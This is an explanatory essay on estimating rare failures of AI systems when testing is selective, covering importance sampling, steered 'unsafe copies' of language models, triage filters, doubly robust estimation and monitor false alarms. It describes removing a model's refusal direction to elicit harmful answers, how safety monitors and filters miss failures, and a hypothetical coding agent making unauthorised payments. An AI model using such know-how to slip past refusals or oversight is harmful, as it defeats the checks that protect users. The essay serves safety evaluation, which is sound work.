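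An agent can learn to handle particular cases and still have the weakness that made it fail on them. Similarly, testing a new chatbot on prompts that an older version failed shows whether those failures have been fixed, but passing is weak evidence that it can handle similar prompts nobody has collected.

### Why the square root

Finding a failure doesn't show how often failures happen. To estimate that rate, Uesato and colleagues used *importance sampling*, which draws likely failures more often and then weights the results to correct for the oversampling. This is inverse-probability weighting applied to scenarios, and it is unbiased for the same reason.

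Let p(x) be the chance that scenario x comes up in ordinary use, f(x) the chance that the agent fails in it, and q(x) the chance of drawing it for a test. Each failure counts as p(x)/q(x). Since any q that satisfies overlap gives an unbiased estimate, the best q is the one that makes the results vary least, which means minimising their average square:

Σ q(x) × f(x) × (p(x)/q(x))² = Σ p(x)²f(x)/q(x)

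At the minimum, moving a little probability from one scenario to another can't reduce the sum. This requires p(x)²f(x)/q(x)² to be the same for every scenario, so

q(x) ∝ p(x)√f(x)

Sampling in direct proportion to f(x) puts too many tests on the worst scenarios. Suppose 1% of poses are hard, with a 1 in 100 chance of a fall, and the other 99% are easy, with a 1 in a million chance.

| Chance of drawing a pose is proportional to | Share of tests on hard poses | Tests needed for the same precision |
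|---|---|---|
| p (random testing) | 1% | 25,000 |
| p√f | 50% | 1,000 |
| pf | 99% | 25,000 |

Testing poses in direct proportion to their failure probability f finds about 100 times as many falls as random testing, but the estimate is no more precise. This is because falls from easy poses rarely turn up, and each one counts 10,000 times as much as a fall from a hard pose. Testing in proportion to √f is a compromise between finding failures and keeping their weights similar. Neyman allocation is almost the same, because it uses √(f(1 − f)), which is close to √f when failures are rare.

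To draw scenarios this way, the researchers pick one at random, look up its predicted risk f and keep it with probability √f. They repeat this until they keep one, then run the agent on it. Discarded scenarios use almost no compute because the predictor takes so little to run.

The measure was the number of runs each method needed for its estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. In driving, the predictor needed 750 runs and random testing needed 11,000, or 14 times as many. With the humanoid, the predictor needed 15,000 and random testing needed 510,000, or 34 times as many. These reductions are much smaller than those for search, because a search can stop at one failure while an estimate has to cover every common kind of failure. The estimates can help a developer choose the most reliable of several agents.

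### Does the new agent fail like the old ones?

The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to how its weaker versions failed. Uesato and colleagues had good evidence for this in their two tasks. They measured the true failure rates with 5 million random episodes per driving agent and 20 million per humanoid agent. If the predictor had overlooked a common kind of failure, its estimates would often have missed the target range. The driving result is especially encouraging because the agents had already trained on unusually difficult tracks, and the predictor still found the remaining failures.

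But the weaker agents in these experiments were earlier stages of the same training runs, with the same bodies and task. A new chatbot may differ from the last one in its training data, tools and abilities. It may also fail because it is more capable, for example by misusing a tool that the earlier chatbot couldn't use. The researchers acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the new failures look nothing like the old ones. Results from two simulated control tasks can't show how often that happens with language models.

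Suppose a company tests a new coding agent. In 10% of scenarios, the agent has to delete files. Older versions often deleted the wrong ones, so the predictor gives these scenarios a risk of 1%, although the new agent deletes the wrong files in only 0.1% of them. In another 0.1% of scenarios, the agent has access to a payment tool. Older versions never managed to use it, so the predictor gives these scenarios a risk of one in a million, the same as it gives all the remaining scenarios. The new agent can use the tool and makes an unauthorised payment in 10% of these scenarios. File deletion and payments each cause one failure per 10,000 runs, so the true failure rate is 2 in 10,000.

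The company does 10,000 runs with square-root sampling. About nine-tenths involve file deletion, and these produce around nine failures. On average, fewer than one run involves the payment tool, so the company has a 91% chance of seeing no payment failure. The estimate is then about 1 in 10,000, half the true rate. In the other 9% of cases, a payment failure appears with a weight 100 times that of a deletion failure, and the estimate jumps to about 12 in 10,000 or more. Like the weighted prevalence estimates, this estimate is correct on average but usually too low.

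The low estimate is also convincing because it rests on nine observed failures. In 10,000 runs, random testing would have found only about one deletion failure, but it would have had a 63% chance of finding at least one payment failure. In this example, the predictor makes the company less likely to discover the new problem.

### The safeguards and their limits

Uesato and colleagues note that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates risk, which keeps it from filtering out too many scenarios. This didn't help with the payment tool, because the older agents were too weak to fail with it.

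For the humanoid, the researchers also used a predictor that gives higher risk to unfamiliar scenarios. It finds the 32 most similar training episodes and calculates

(b + F)/(2b + F + S)

where F is the total similarity of those that ended in failure, S is the total for those that didn't, and b is a learned constant. If nothing in the training data resembles the new scenario, F and S are both close to zero and the predicted risk is about one half. The scenario then gets plenty of tests. But, like the uncertainty bonus, this works only if the scenario looks unfamiliar. The older coding agents had met the payment tool many times without incident, so the predictor would find 32 similar episodes and no failures.

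A developer can also replace the square root with a smaller power of f, which spreads the tests more evenly. The fourth root would raise the chance of seeing a payment failure from 9% to 41%. The researchers suggest a smaller power when the predictor underestimates risk, but a developer usually won't know that it does.

The last safeguard is to run random tests alongside the ones the predictor chooses. If the random tests find several failures, the developer uses the estimate from those tests. Otherwise, it uses the predictor's. This takes at most twice as much testing as random testing alone, so it limits the waste from a bad predictor, but it does less to protect the estimate. If "several" means at least three, 10,000 random runs of the coding agent would find that many failures only about a third of the time. The rest of the time, the company would use the predictor's estimate, which is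 probably half the true rate. It would learn more by checking the score the predictor gave each failure in the random runs, because even one failure with a score near zero is a sign of a blind spot.

### Rare outputs of language models

A language model's failures can be rare because only unusual prompts cause them. A failure can also be rare on a single prompt, because the model's output is partly random and it may refuse a request thousands of times before it complies.

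Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often very small models, with one to four layers, would produce a particular next token (a word or part of a word) when given random input. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them with about 4.3 billion random inputs per model and input type, then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

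Importance sampling did best. It searched for inputs that produced the target token and weighted them by how likely they were to occur. Wu and Hilton point out that this is a form of red-teaming, and that any red-teaming method can estimate the token's probability if someone can calculate the weights. It also shares red-teaming's main weakness, since the estimate is zero if the search finds no such inputs.

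Their alternative can estimate how likely a failure is without finding one. It splits the model's internal activity on each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines each first part with every second part. This turns n real samples into n² artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare token even if no real sample did. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts may not be.

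*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) returned to the same benchmark. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which also removed the zeros. A developer couldn't do this, because the true probability is what they want to estimate. Without the adjustment, the importance-sampling estimates for the rarest tokens were often zero, while the method that recombines internal activity tended to overestimate. That method beat Parulekar and Liu's own, less biased method when they penalised underestimates heavily. For catastrophic failures, a developer might reasonably prefer an overestimate to an underestimate.

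Both papers concern single tokens from tiny models, so neither shows that the methods work for harmful answers from a modern chatbot.

### An unsafe copy of the model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied complete answers from open models of up to about 14 billion parameters, using 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when 10,000 answers were sampled per request. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

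Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so the study used an unsafe copy of each model to produce harmful answers more often. The difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless requests gives a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing that direction while the model writes makes it refuse less, without extra training.

They then sampled answers from the unsafe copy and had another language model judge whether each was harmful. A harmful answer x counts as

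(chance that the original writes x)/(chance that the copy writes x)

and the average over all samples, with harmless answers counting as zero, estimates how often the original gives a harmful answer. For example, suppose the original gives harmful answers 1 time in 10,000 and the copy 1 time in 10, with every harmful answer 1,000 times likelier from the copy. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 50 will be harmful, and each counts as 1/1,000. The estimate is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original would have a 95% chance of finding nothing.

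The judge's verdict depends only on the answer, so f is either 0 or 1 and the square root can be dropped, since it equals f. The ideal copy would write only harmful answers, in the same relative proportions as the original.

Long answers make the weights unstable, because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. If every ratio were off by 2% in the same direction, the weight of a 300-token answer would be off by a factor of about 380. Angell and colleagues therefore let the copy write only the beginning of an answer and the original write the rest, where all the ratios are 1. They can also blend the two models' predictions for each token, so that anything the original might write remains possible. This limits the weights only loosely, since a weight could still reach about a million with an equal blend over 20 tokens. They chose the strength of the steering, the switching point and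 the blend by testing different settings on a tenth of the requests.

### How good are the estimates?

With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues also tested for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions. Across all their tests, they report similar accuracy with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The advantage was greater for flattery, which was rarer.

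The comparison is weakest for the rarest harms. If 10,000 ordinary samples contain one harmful answer, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, which introduces selection bias. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, the ordinary estimate is at least 1 in 10,000, or at least ten times too high. The comparison therefore can't show how accurate the method is at such low rates, although some of its estimates are far lower, including 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4.

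A small change in wording, with practically the same meaning, raised the estimate for that request to 1.5 in 1,000. The researchers used another model, Grok-3, to write 25 versions of nearly every request, then sampled ordinary answers to the versions with the highest estimates. In a test on 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 samples for 11% of the original requests and 61% of the riskiest rewrites. This is good evidence that the estimates identify risky wording. But a low estimate for one prompt is weak evidence that the model will answer safely when the next user asks for the same thing in different words.

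They also used estimates from 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewrites at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups. Predicting the risk from an entirely new kind of request would be a harder test.

The unsafe copy is useful only if it produces the harmful answers that the original would produce, which is much the same assumption as the one behind using weaker agents. Removing the tendency to refuse should reveal answers that refusal normally prevents, but it may not reveal harm with another cause, such as mistaken medical advice that the original would not refuse to give. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that the estimate can collapse even when the copy produces many more failures.

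Angell and colleagues also note that their method needs access to the model's weights, that the judge can be wrong, and that their prompts came from small existing datasets instead of ordinary traffic. They didn't test reasoning models or conversations with several turns. Long agent runs, which are among the most expensive safety tests, would probably be harder still, because the importance weights would have to cover many more steps.

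### Estimating without an unsafe copy

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes using only the original model and sampling more from the most informative unfinished answers. This removes the need for an unsafe copy of the model, but a harmful answer that begins like an ordinary one could still get few samples.

Outside testers often can't see a model's weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 give extremely long answers, using only prompts and responses. The method breaks one rare event into several more common ones. For example, it might keep the 10% of prompts with the longest answers, vary them to produce new prompts with answers at least as long, and then keep the top 10% again. After three such steps, the remaining prompts represent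 about one in a thousand of the original distribution.

This requires a score that rises gradually towards failure, such as the length of an answer. Uesato and colleagues ruled out similar methods for their agents because a record of whether a robot fell doesn't provide such a score. A developer could use a harm score from a learned judge, but the judge would have the same blind spots as in automated red-teaming. Eshra and colleagues generated their prompts from random numbers. They warn that their results are for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

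## Filling in missing outcomes and judging a new filter from old data

A developer who has trained a new triage filter wants to know whether it would find a larger number of dangerous outputs than the old one. The developer already has logs of which outputs the old filter selected and what reviewers found in them. *Off-policy evaluation* means using such logs to estimate how well a different decision rule, or "policy", would have done. Here, the policy is the filter's rule for choosing which outputs to test.

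### Where two filters disagree

Suppose the new filter also picks 2,000 of last week's 100,000 outputs. The old filter picked 1,500 of the same outputs, and reviewers found 70 of those dangerous. The other 10 dangerous outputs were among the 500 that only the old filter picked. There are no verdicts for the 500 that only the new filter picked.

The new filter would therefore have found between 70 and 570 dangerous outputs. It beats the old filter if more than 10 of its 500 new picks are dangerous, but the logs don't record how many are. Extra months of logs from the old filter would have the same gap, because off-policy evaluation, like prevalence estimation, depends on overlap.

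If the developer kept the outputs, it can settle the question with 500 reviews, whereas a bank can't go back and learn whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Suppose reviewers find 25 dangerous outputs among the new picks. The new filter's total is then 95, compared with 80 for the old one. Each filter's recall is its total divided by the same unknown number of dangerous outputs, so the ratio of the new filter's recall to the old filter's is 95/80, or about 1.2, however many dangerous outputs both missed.

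A developer who had been checking a random 1% of rejected outputs could use inverse-probability weighting instead. Each dangerous output among the new picks that was checked counts as 100. The estimate averages 95, which is correct, but there is a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) that the checks included none of the 25 dangerous outputs among the new picks. The estimate is then 70, and the new filter looks worse than the old one.

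Comparing the two filters' AUCs only on outputs that already have verdicts may reveal little about which filter is better. In *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) trained versions of a credit-scoring model with different settings and measured each version's AUC both on loans that the lender had accepted and on an unbiased sample of applicants. The rank correlation between the two sets of AUCs was 0.0132, so the order on accepted loans was practically unrelated to the order on all applicants. Noise could account for part of this result if the versions differed little in quality, but successive triage filters may also differ little.

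### Imputation with a surrogate

*Imputation* fills in missing values with guesses. In a triage loop, a surrogate like those in active testing can estimate the probability that each untested output is dangerous. The developer then adds these probabilities to the number of dangerous outputs that reviewers found. If reviewers found 80 and the predictions for the 98,000 rejected outputs add up to 30, the estimated total is 110. This is close to the true total of 120, and it varies less from week to week than the weighted estimates do.

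This works only if the surrogate's predictions are right on average for untested outputs. A surrogate trained on the filter's picks has to extrapolate to those outputs. If there were 400 misses instead of 40 and they all resembled harmless outputs, the surrogate would still predict 30. Test results for rejected outputs could show that the surrogate is wrong, but a filter with a strict threshold never sends those outputs for testing.

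Imputation is especially unreliable for comparing filters. If the surrogate spreads its 30 predicted misses evenly across the rejected region, the 500 new picks get a total of 0.15 predicted dangerous outputs, and the developer concludes that the new filter would have found about 70. Using the old filter's own scores as the surrogate causes a similar problem, because they predict few dangerous outputs among those the old filter considered safe, which is where a better filter should have its advantage.

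Repeating the imputation doesn't help. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* presents an algorithm for hospital records that count every untested patient as healthy. It repeatedly replaces those labels with a model's estimates and retrains the model on them. An extra term in the training objective lowers the estimates for untested patients whom doctors were likely to test. For patients with no chance of being tested, this term has no effect and the algorithm keeps its initial guess. Rejected outputs also have no chance of being tested when the filter's threshold is strict.

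### The doubly robust estimator

Random checks can correct a surrogate's mistakes. Let mᵢ be the surrogate's predicted probability that output i is dangerous. As before, yᵢ is the true label, πᵢ is the inclusion probability, and Iᵢ is 1 if the output got the costly test and 0 otherwise. The *doubly robust estimator* of the number of dangerous outputs is

T̂ = Σ mᵢ + Σ Iᵢ(yᵢ − mᵢ)/πᵢ

The first sum is the surrogate's prediction for the whole pool. The second adds up the surrogate's errors on the tested outputs, with each error weighted to stand for similar untested outputs. To evaluate a new filter, the developer restricts both sums to the outputs that filter would have picked.

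The name comes from the fact that the estimate is right on average if either the probabilities or the surrogate is right. Suppose the probabilities are right. Iᵢ/πᵢ then averages 1, so the estimator averages

Σ mᵢ + Σ (yᵢ − mᵢ) = Σ yᵢ

The surrogate's predictions cancel out, however bad they are.

Now suppose the probabilities are wrong but the surrogate is right, meaning that mᵢ is the true chance that an output with those features is dangerous. Among outputs with the same features, yᵢ − mᵢ averages zero. If selection depends only on recorded features, it averages zero among the tested ones too. The second sum then averages zero even with the wrong weights, and the first sum is already correct. (Both arguments assume that the surrogate was trained on verdicts other than those in the formula.)

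Double robustness is most useful to people who have to estimate the selection probabilities, such as a researcher studying how doctors chose which patients to test. A developer who logged the probabilities already has an unbiased estimate, so the surrogate's only possible benefit is to make it more precise. With a strict threshold, the second sum has no terms from the rejected region, so the estimate there comes entirely from the surrogate's predictions.

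### Why the surrogate barely helps with rare misses

In the earlier design, reviewers read all 2,000 high-scoring outputs and a random 1% of the rest, and weighting alone gives a standard deviation of about 63. We can add the surrogate that spreads 30 predicted misses evenly over the 98,000 rejected outputs, which gives each a predicted probability of about 0.0003 of being a miss.

In a week when the checks find no misses, the surrogate adds 30 to the estimate. But it also predicted about 0.3 misses among the 980 checked outputs, which were all safe, and weighting this error gives a correction of −30. The estimate is therefore about 80, the same as without the surrogate. If the checks find one miss, the estimate is about 180 with or without the surrogate.

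The variance of the estimate from the rejected region is

Σ (1/πᵢ − 1)(yᵢ − mᵢ)²

For each of the 40 misses, the surrogate reduces the error only from 1 to 0.9997, so the standard deviation stays at about 63. The surrogate's total is close to the truth, but it doesn't identify which outputs are the misses.

A sharper surrogate would help somewhat. Suppose it assigns a 50% chance of being dangerous to each of 40 outputs, which include 20 of the 40 misses, and practically no chance to all the others. The standard deviation would fall from 63 to about 54. But the developer would do better to send those 40 outputs to reviewers, who would find the 20 misses, reducing the standard deviation to about 44.

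*Prediction-powered inference* is a newer name for closely related methods, which combine a model's predictions for a large unlabelled dataset with a correction from a smaller labelled one. In the basic version, the labelled cases are a uniform random sample, and the estimated prevalence is the average prediction over the whole pool plus the average of yᵢ − mᵢ over the sample. This is the doubly robust formula with equal sampling probabilities. The estimator Li and colleagues used for their opinion survey extends the idea to unequal probabilities.

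These methods can save many reviews when the outcome is common. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the share of outputs that contain advice, the true share is half, and a surrogate is right 90% of the time, with equally many errors in each direction. With 1,000 randomly sampled reviews, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points without the surrogate and 1.0 points with it. Reaching 1.0 points without the surrogate would take 2,500 reviews. For rare misses, these methods save few reviews unless the surrogate can identify individual misses. If a sample contains no misses, the rule of three still gives a more realistic upper limit than the usual standard error.

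### Reject inference in lending

Lenders see repayments only from the applicants they accepted. For decades they have imputed outcomes for the others, a practice they call *reject inference*. Researchers usually can't tell whether it works, because nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could test it in *Fighting Sampling Bias* because Monedo, a lender that issued small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some that it would normally have rejected.

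The rest of the data was 39,579 accepted applications and 18,047 rejected ones. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. Of the accepted loans, 39% were bad, compared with 66% of the randomly approved ones.

The researchers first tested ways of estimating a model's performance without the random loans. Their own method, Bayesian evaluation, gives each rejected applicant a probability of default, for instance from the lender's model at the time. It uses these probabilities to draw a random label for each rejected applicant, calculates the new model's performance on accepted and rejected applicants together, and averages the results over many draws. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error), measured against performance on the random loans. The bad rate is for the 20% to 40% of applicants that the new model rates as safest.

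| Evaluation method | Error in AUC | Error in bad rate |
|---|---|---|
| Use accepted loans only | 0.123 | 3.6 points |
| Weight the accepted loans | 0.128 | 3.2 points |
| Doubly robust | not applicable | 11.7 points |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 1.3 points |

The doubly robust estimator's error was three times as large as the error from ignoring the rejected applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting from 2,409 features and to the changes they had to make for lending, where a rejection produces no outcome to learn from. The estimator's guarantee doesn't apply when both the probabilities and the predictions are wrong. A developer with logged random checks would be in a better position.

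The gains from using imputed outcomes in training were smaller. The researchers' own procedure raised the AUC on the random loans from 0.798 to 0.817 and lowered the bad rate from 23.9% to 22.1%. Of the nine corrections they tried, only four had a better average ranking than ignoring the rejected applicants. The worst was labeling every rejected applicant as bad, which reduced the AUC to 0.668. The equivalent in AI testing is recording every rejected output as safe. This would create far fewer wrong labels, but it would mislabel every unsafe output that the filter missed.

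Their training procedure is deliberately cautious. It first discards the rejected applicants who are most and least similar to the accepted ones. A simple model then labels only the remaining applicants whose outcomes it can predict confidently, and a more powerful model trains on the enlarged dataset. Most of the improvement came from the discarding step. The researchers found that trying to remove all the bias made predictions worse, because the guessed labels added too much noise. This caution is sensible for a lender, but a developer who copied the procedure would leave out the most unfamiliar outputs, which may include new kinds of failure.

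The researchers estimate that better evaluation would add $29.27 to the profit on a typical loan and better training would add $2.97, but they had to assume the loan sizes, interest rates and losses. They also invented the winning methods, and several of the researchers had worked at Monedo. The real data came from one lender. Still, the random loans make this much stronger evidence than a test on accepted loans alone.

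Bayesian evaluation assumes that the old scores give roughly correct probabilities for the rejected applicants. In simulations, it was better than ignoring those applicants even when the scores were very noisy, but its error could still be large. In one simulation, the bad rate estimated from accepted loans was about 1% when the true rate was 21%, and Bayesian evaluation removed only about half of that error. A random sample like Monedo's could reveal the remaining error, which data from accepted loans couldn't.

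The accuracy of Bayesian evaluation for Monedo would be too low for most AI testing. An error of 1.3 percentage points is small when a fifth or more of loans go bad, but the same error in the danger rate of rejected outputs would amount to about 1,270 outputs a week, when the true number of misses is 40. Also, while rejected loan applicants are riskier than accepted ones, rejected outputs are mostly safer than tested ones, so the surrogate has to find a few dangerous cases among a huge number of harmless ones.

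### Drawing the missing labels many times

Bayesian evaluation averages over random draws, and *multiple imputation* also uses the spread of the draws to show how uncertain the result is. Dervovic and Cashmore (2025), in *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, apply multiple imputation to measures such as precision, recall and AUC. They fill in each missing label at random, using its predicted probability, and calculate recall as if the labels were real. They repeat this many times to get a range of plausible values.

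In the running example, where the surrogate predicts 30 misses, 95% of the draws would contain between about 19 and 41. This puts recall between 66% and 81%, which only just includes the true 67%. If the rejected region contained 400 misses and the surrogate still predicted 30, the range would be the same, even though true recall would be 17%. The range accounts for random variation between draws, but not for errors in the surrogate's predicted probabilities.

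Dervovic and Cashmore prove that their method tolerates errors in the individual probabilities as long as those are right on average. In tests on six public datasets with 30% of the labels missing at random, the method's average error in recall was about 1.0 percentage point, while ignoring the unlabelled cases gave an error of 1.5 points. When they gave every missing label a 50% chance of being positive instead of using calibrated predictions, the error rose to about 10 points.

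The conditions in these tests are much easier than those in a triage loop. At most 30% of the labels were missing, compared with 98% in the running example. The researchers also calibrated the probabilities on fully labelled training data and hid labels only in the test data. A developer with a strict threshold has no labelled data from the rejected region to calibrate on. Random checks could supply some, but 980 checks would usually contain no misses.

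Ignoring the unlabelled cases did, however, give more accurate estimates of recall than multiple imputation when positive labels were more or less likely to be missing than negative ones. This is probably because the researchers hid labels at random within each class. The positives that kept their labels were therefore typical of all positives, and recall among them was a fair estimate. The same was true in Corbin and colleagues' simulations where selection depended only on the outcome. A triage filter leaves low-scoring positives unlabelled, so this result gives developers no reason to trust recall on tested cases.

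### Several decision-makers

Chen and colleagues use disagreements between decision-makers instead of guessing the missing outcomes. They treat the assignment of cases to decision-makers as an *instrumental variable*, meaning something that affects which cases get tested but has no other connection with whether those cases are dangerous.

Suppose software randomly assigns outputs of a certain kind to two staff members, who decide which ones go to experts. The strict one sends 20%, and the experts identify 2% of all the outputs assigned to that person as dangerous. For the lenient one, the figures are 60% and 5%.

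Because outputs were assigned at random, the strict person and the lenient person received outputs with the same true danger rate, apart from chance. The strict person's results are consistent with any rate from 2% to 82%, because 80% of that person's outputs have no verdicts. The lenient person's results are consistent with any rate from 5% to 45%. The true rate has to be in both ranges, so it is between 5% and 45%. In general, the combined range runs from the highest lower limit to the lowest upper limit.

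To get an exact answer, the developer would divide the extra danger found by the extra share tested, which here gives (5% − 2%)/(60% − 20%), or 7.5%. This is the danger rate among the additional outputs that the lenient person sends. It can stand for all the outputs only if the additional ones are typical. Chen and colleagues give a more general form of this condition, which holds, for example, if the records contain everything that helps to predict danger. But staff generally send the most worrying outputs first, so the additional ones are probably not typical.

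Data can sometimes refute the assumption of random assignment. If one person tested 90% of their outputs and found that 1% were dangerous, the true rate could be at most 11%, even if every untested output was dangerous. If another person had already found that 15% of theirs were dangerous, the two can't have received similar outputs unless the samples were small. Overlapping ranges don't prove that the assignment was random or that the exact estimate is right.

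The researchers tested their methods on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes, and simulated ten loan officers who each hid some outcomes. A classifier trained to do well in the worst case allowed by the ranges was more accurate than one trained on the exact formula, even when the researchers generated the data so that the formula was valid. They suspect this is because the formula's ratio is hard to estimate. Weighting by recorded features did about as well as ignoring the selection bias, because the simulated officers also relied on information missing from the records.

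An AI developer could assign outputs at random to several filters instead of several people. That would help if the filters select different outputs, but each one selects very few for testing. Even if ten filters with a 2% budget each chose entirely different outputs, 80% of the outputs would remain unselected, and the worst-case range for prevalence would still be 80 percentage points wide. A small random sample of the rejected outputs would narrow the range far more.

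### Known positives and unlabelled cases

*Positive-unlabeled learning* trains a classifier on examples known to belong to one class and unlabelled examples that could belong to either. A triage loop seems to provide such data, with 80 confirmed dangerous outputs and 98,000 rejected, unlabelled ones.

The simplest methods assume that the known positives are a random sample of all positives. If a fraction c of all dangerous outputs have labels, then

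P(labelled | X) = c × P(dangerous | X)

The developer can train a model to predict whether an output has a label, then divide each prediction by c, the share of dangerous outputs that have labels, to get the chance that the output is dangerous. To estimate c, the developer averages the model's predictions for dangerous outputs held out of training.

A strict threshold breaks this method. All 80 known dangerous outputs score above the threshold and all 98,000 unlabelled ones score below it, so a model given the score can separate the two groups perfectly. It predicts 1 for every known dangerous output, which gives c = 1 and an estimate of no misses. The developer would get this estimate however many dangerous outputs the filter had missed, and only verdicts on outputs below the threshold could show that it was wrong.

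*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of learning to find false alarms, which use up reviewers' time. The method examines only agent runs that a safety monitor has flagged, so it can't find unsafe runs that the monitor missed. Across four combinations of monitor and benchmark, between 39% and 58% of alarms were false, and the monitors' scores didn't separate them from the genuine ones.

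Here the "positive" class is safe runs. For each combination, the researchers started with 40 known-safe runs that the monitor had passed. The unlabelled cases were the runs it had flagged, some of which were also safe. The known examples are unrepresentative of safe runs because the monitor's selection excluded those it had wrongly flagged.

To deal with this, Yan and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish known safe runs from alarms. They use it to shift the numerical representations of the safe runs towards the boundary between the two groups, which makes them more like alarms. They also reduce how strongly training pushes plausible false alarms down the ranking, and combine the rankings from several models. The method assumes that false alarms resemble these shifted safe runs, which reviewers can test by reading the top-ranked alarms.

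The four test sets contained 510 alarms, of which 239 were false. When reviewers could read 27 alarms, the new ranking gave them 22.7 false ones on average over three training runs, compared with 12 for the monitors' own scores, 17 for the best earlier method of this kind, and 18 for a small language model that judged each run again. On a larger benchmark with 4,054 alarms, of which 638 were false, the top 5% included 94 false alarms with the new ranking and 34 with the monitors' scores.

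The ranking is much weaker further down. Its AUC averaged 0.62 across the four test sets, so it placed a false alarm above a genuine one only 62% of the time. It also doesn't estimate how many alarms are false. The researchers calculate a quantity that controls how many alarms get protection during training, but they explicitly don't offer it as an estimate of the share of false alarms, and it ranged from 1% to 2.4%, far below the actual share. A developer who needed an estimate would have to review a random sample of the alarms.

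## Choosing which models get full testing

Developers also have to ration tests of whole models. A developer saves many copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and may update the model every few weeks after release. Any of these versions could behave differently from the others, but running the full set of dangerous-capability and alignment tests on all of them takes too long. Developers therefore often use scores from quicker tests, such as short automated benchmarks, to choose which versions get the full set.

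### Too few models for random checks

Random sampling gives much less protection with models than with outputs. Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints and can fully test four. If one checkpoint is dangerous, a random draw has only a 20% chance of including it. If the number of dangerous checkpoints is unknown and all four pass, as many as nine of the other 16 could still be dangerous at the 95% confidence level.

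Tests of earlier models also provide little information about the newest one, because developers build new models to do things the old ones couldn't. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that threshold, so a predictor fitted to earlier models' test results would have had to extrapolate.

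### Fifty versions of one robot

A developer can sometimes compare versions better by choosing harder tests. Uesato and colleagues also used their failure predictor, which learned from falls earlier in training, to look for the most reliable of 50 versions of a simulated humanoid. They took the versions at even intervals over training, leaving out the early period when the robot fell often. They then estimated each version's failure rate and picked the one with the lowest estimate, choosing at random if several tied.

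With random starting poses, 36 of the 50 versions never fell during testing, so their estimated failure rates were all zero and the researchers couldn't rank them. Random testing still hadn't identified the best versions after 500,000 episodes, more than the robot's training had taken. Testing with the predictor soon made the weak versions fall, and it led to a version expected to last more than three times as many attempts before a fall.

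Checkpoints that all pass a safety benchmark are tied in the same way, and harder tests could separate them. But the experiment doesn't support skipping models, because the predictor selected which poses to test while all 50 versions remained candidates for testing.

### Predicting the scores of better models

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested whether results from old models help predict the scores of new ones. It compared 11 ways to estimate a model's score on a full benchmark from its answers to a few questions. The simplest averages the model's results on a random sample of questions. The others also use the results of earlier models that had answered every question.

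The study covered 19 benchmarks, with results for at least 84 models on each. In one test, the researchers fitted the methods to a random three-quarters of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. In another, they fitted the methods to the lowest-scoring half and predicted the scores of the top 30%, which is closer to what a developer faces when a new model improves on its predecessors. The table gives the average error in percentage points for three of the methods.

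| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Better models, 50 questions | Similar models, 200 questions | Better models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random question sets | 2.7 | 12.8 | 1.4 | 11.1 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The regression had the lowest error of all 11 methods on models similar to those it was trained on, when each model answered 50 questions. On better models, its error was almost three times that of a plain average. Asking 200 questions instead of 50 more than halved the plain average's error but hardly reduced the regression's, because the extra answers didn't correct what it had learned from weaker models.

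One likely reason is that all the earlier models failed some of the questions. For those questions, the regression has no data on what a correct answer implies about the total score, so it gives them no weight, and a new model's correct answers don't raise its predicted score. The same would happen with a test of bioweapons knowledge that every earlier model had failed. The table doesn't show whether the predictions were too high or too low, but a regression that ignores new abilities would tend to underestimate the new model's score, which is the more harmful error when the score measures danger.

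AIPW is the doubly robust estimator with equal sampling probabilities. Here, its surrogate is fitted to earlier models' results. With 50 questions, AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks even for better models, but its average advantage was small and almost disappeared at 200 questions.

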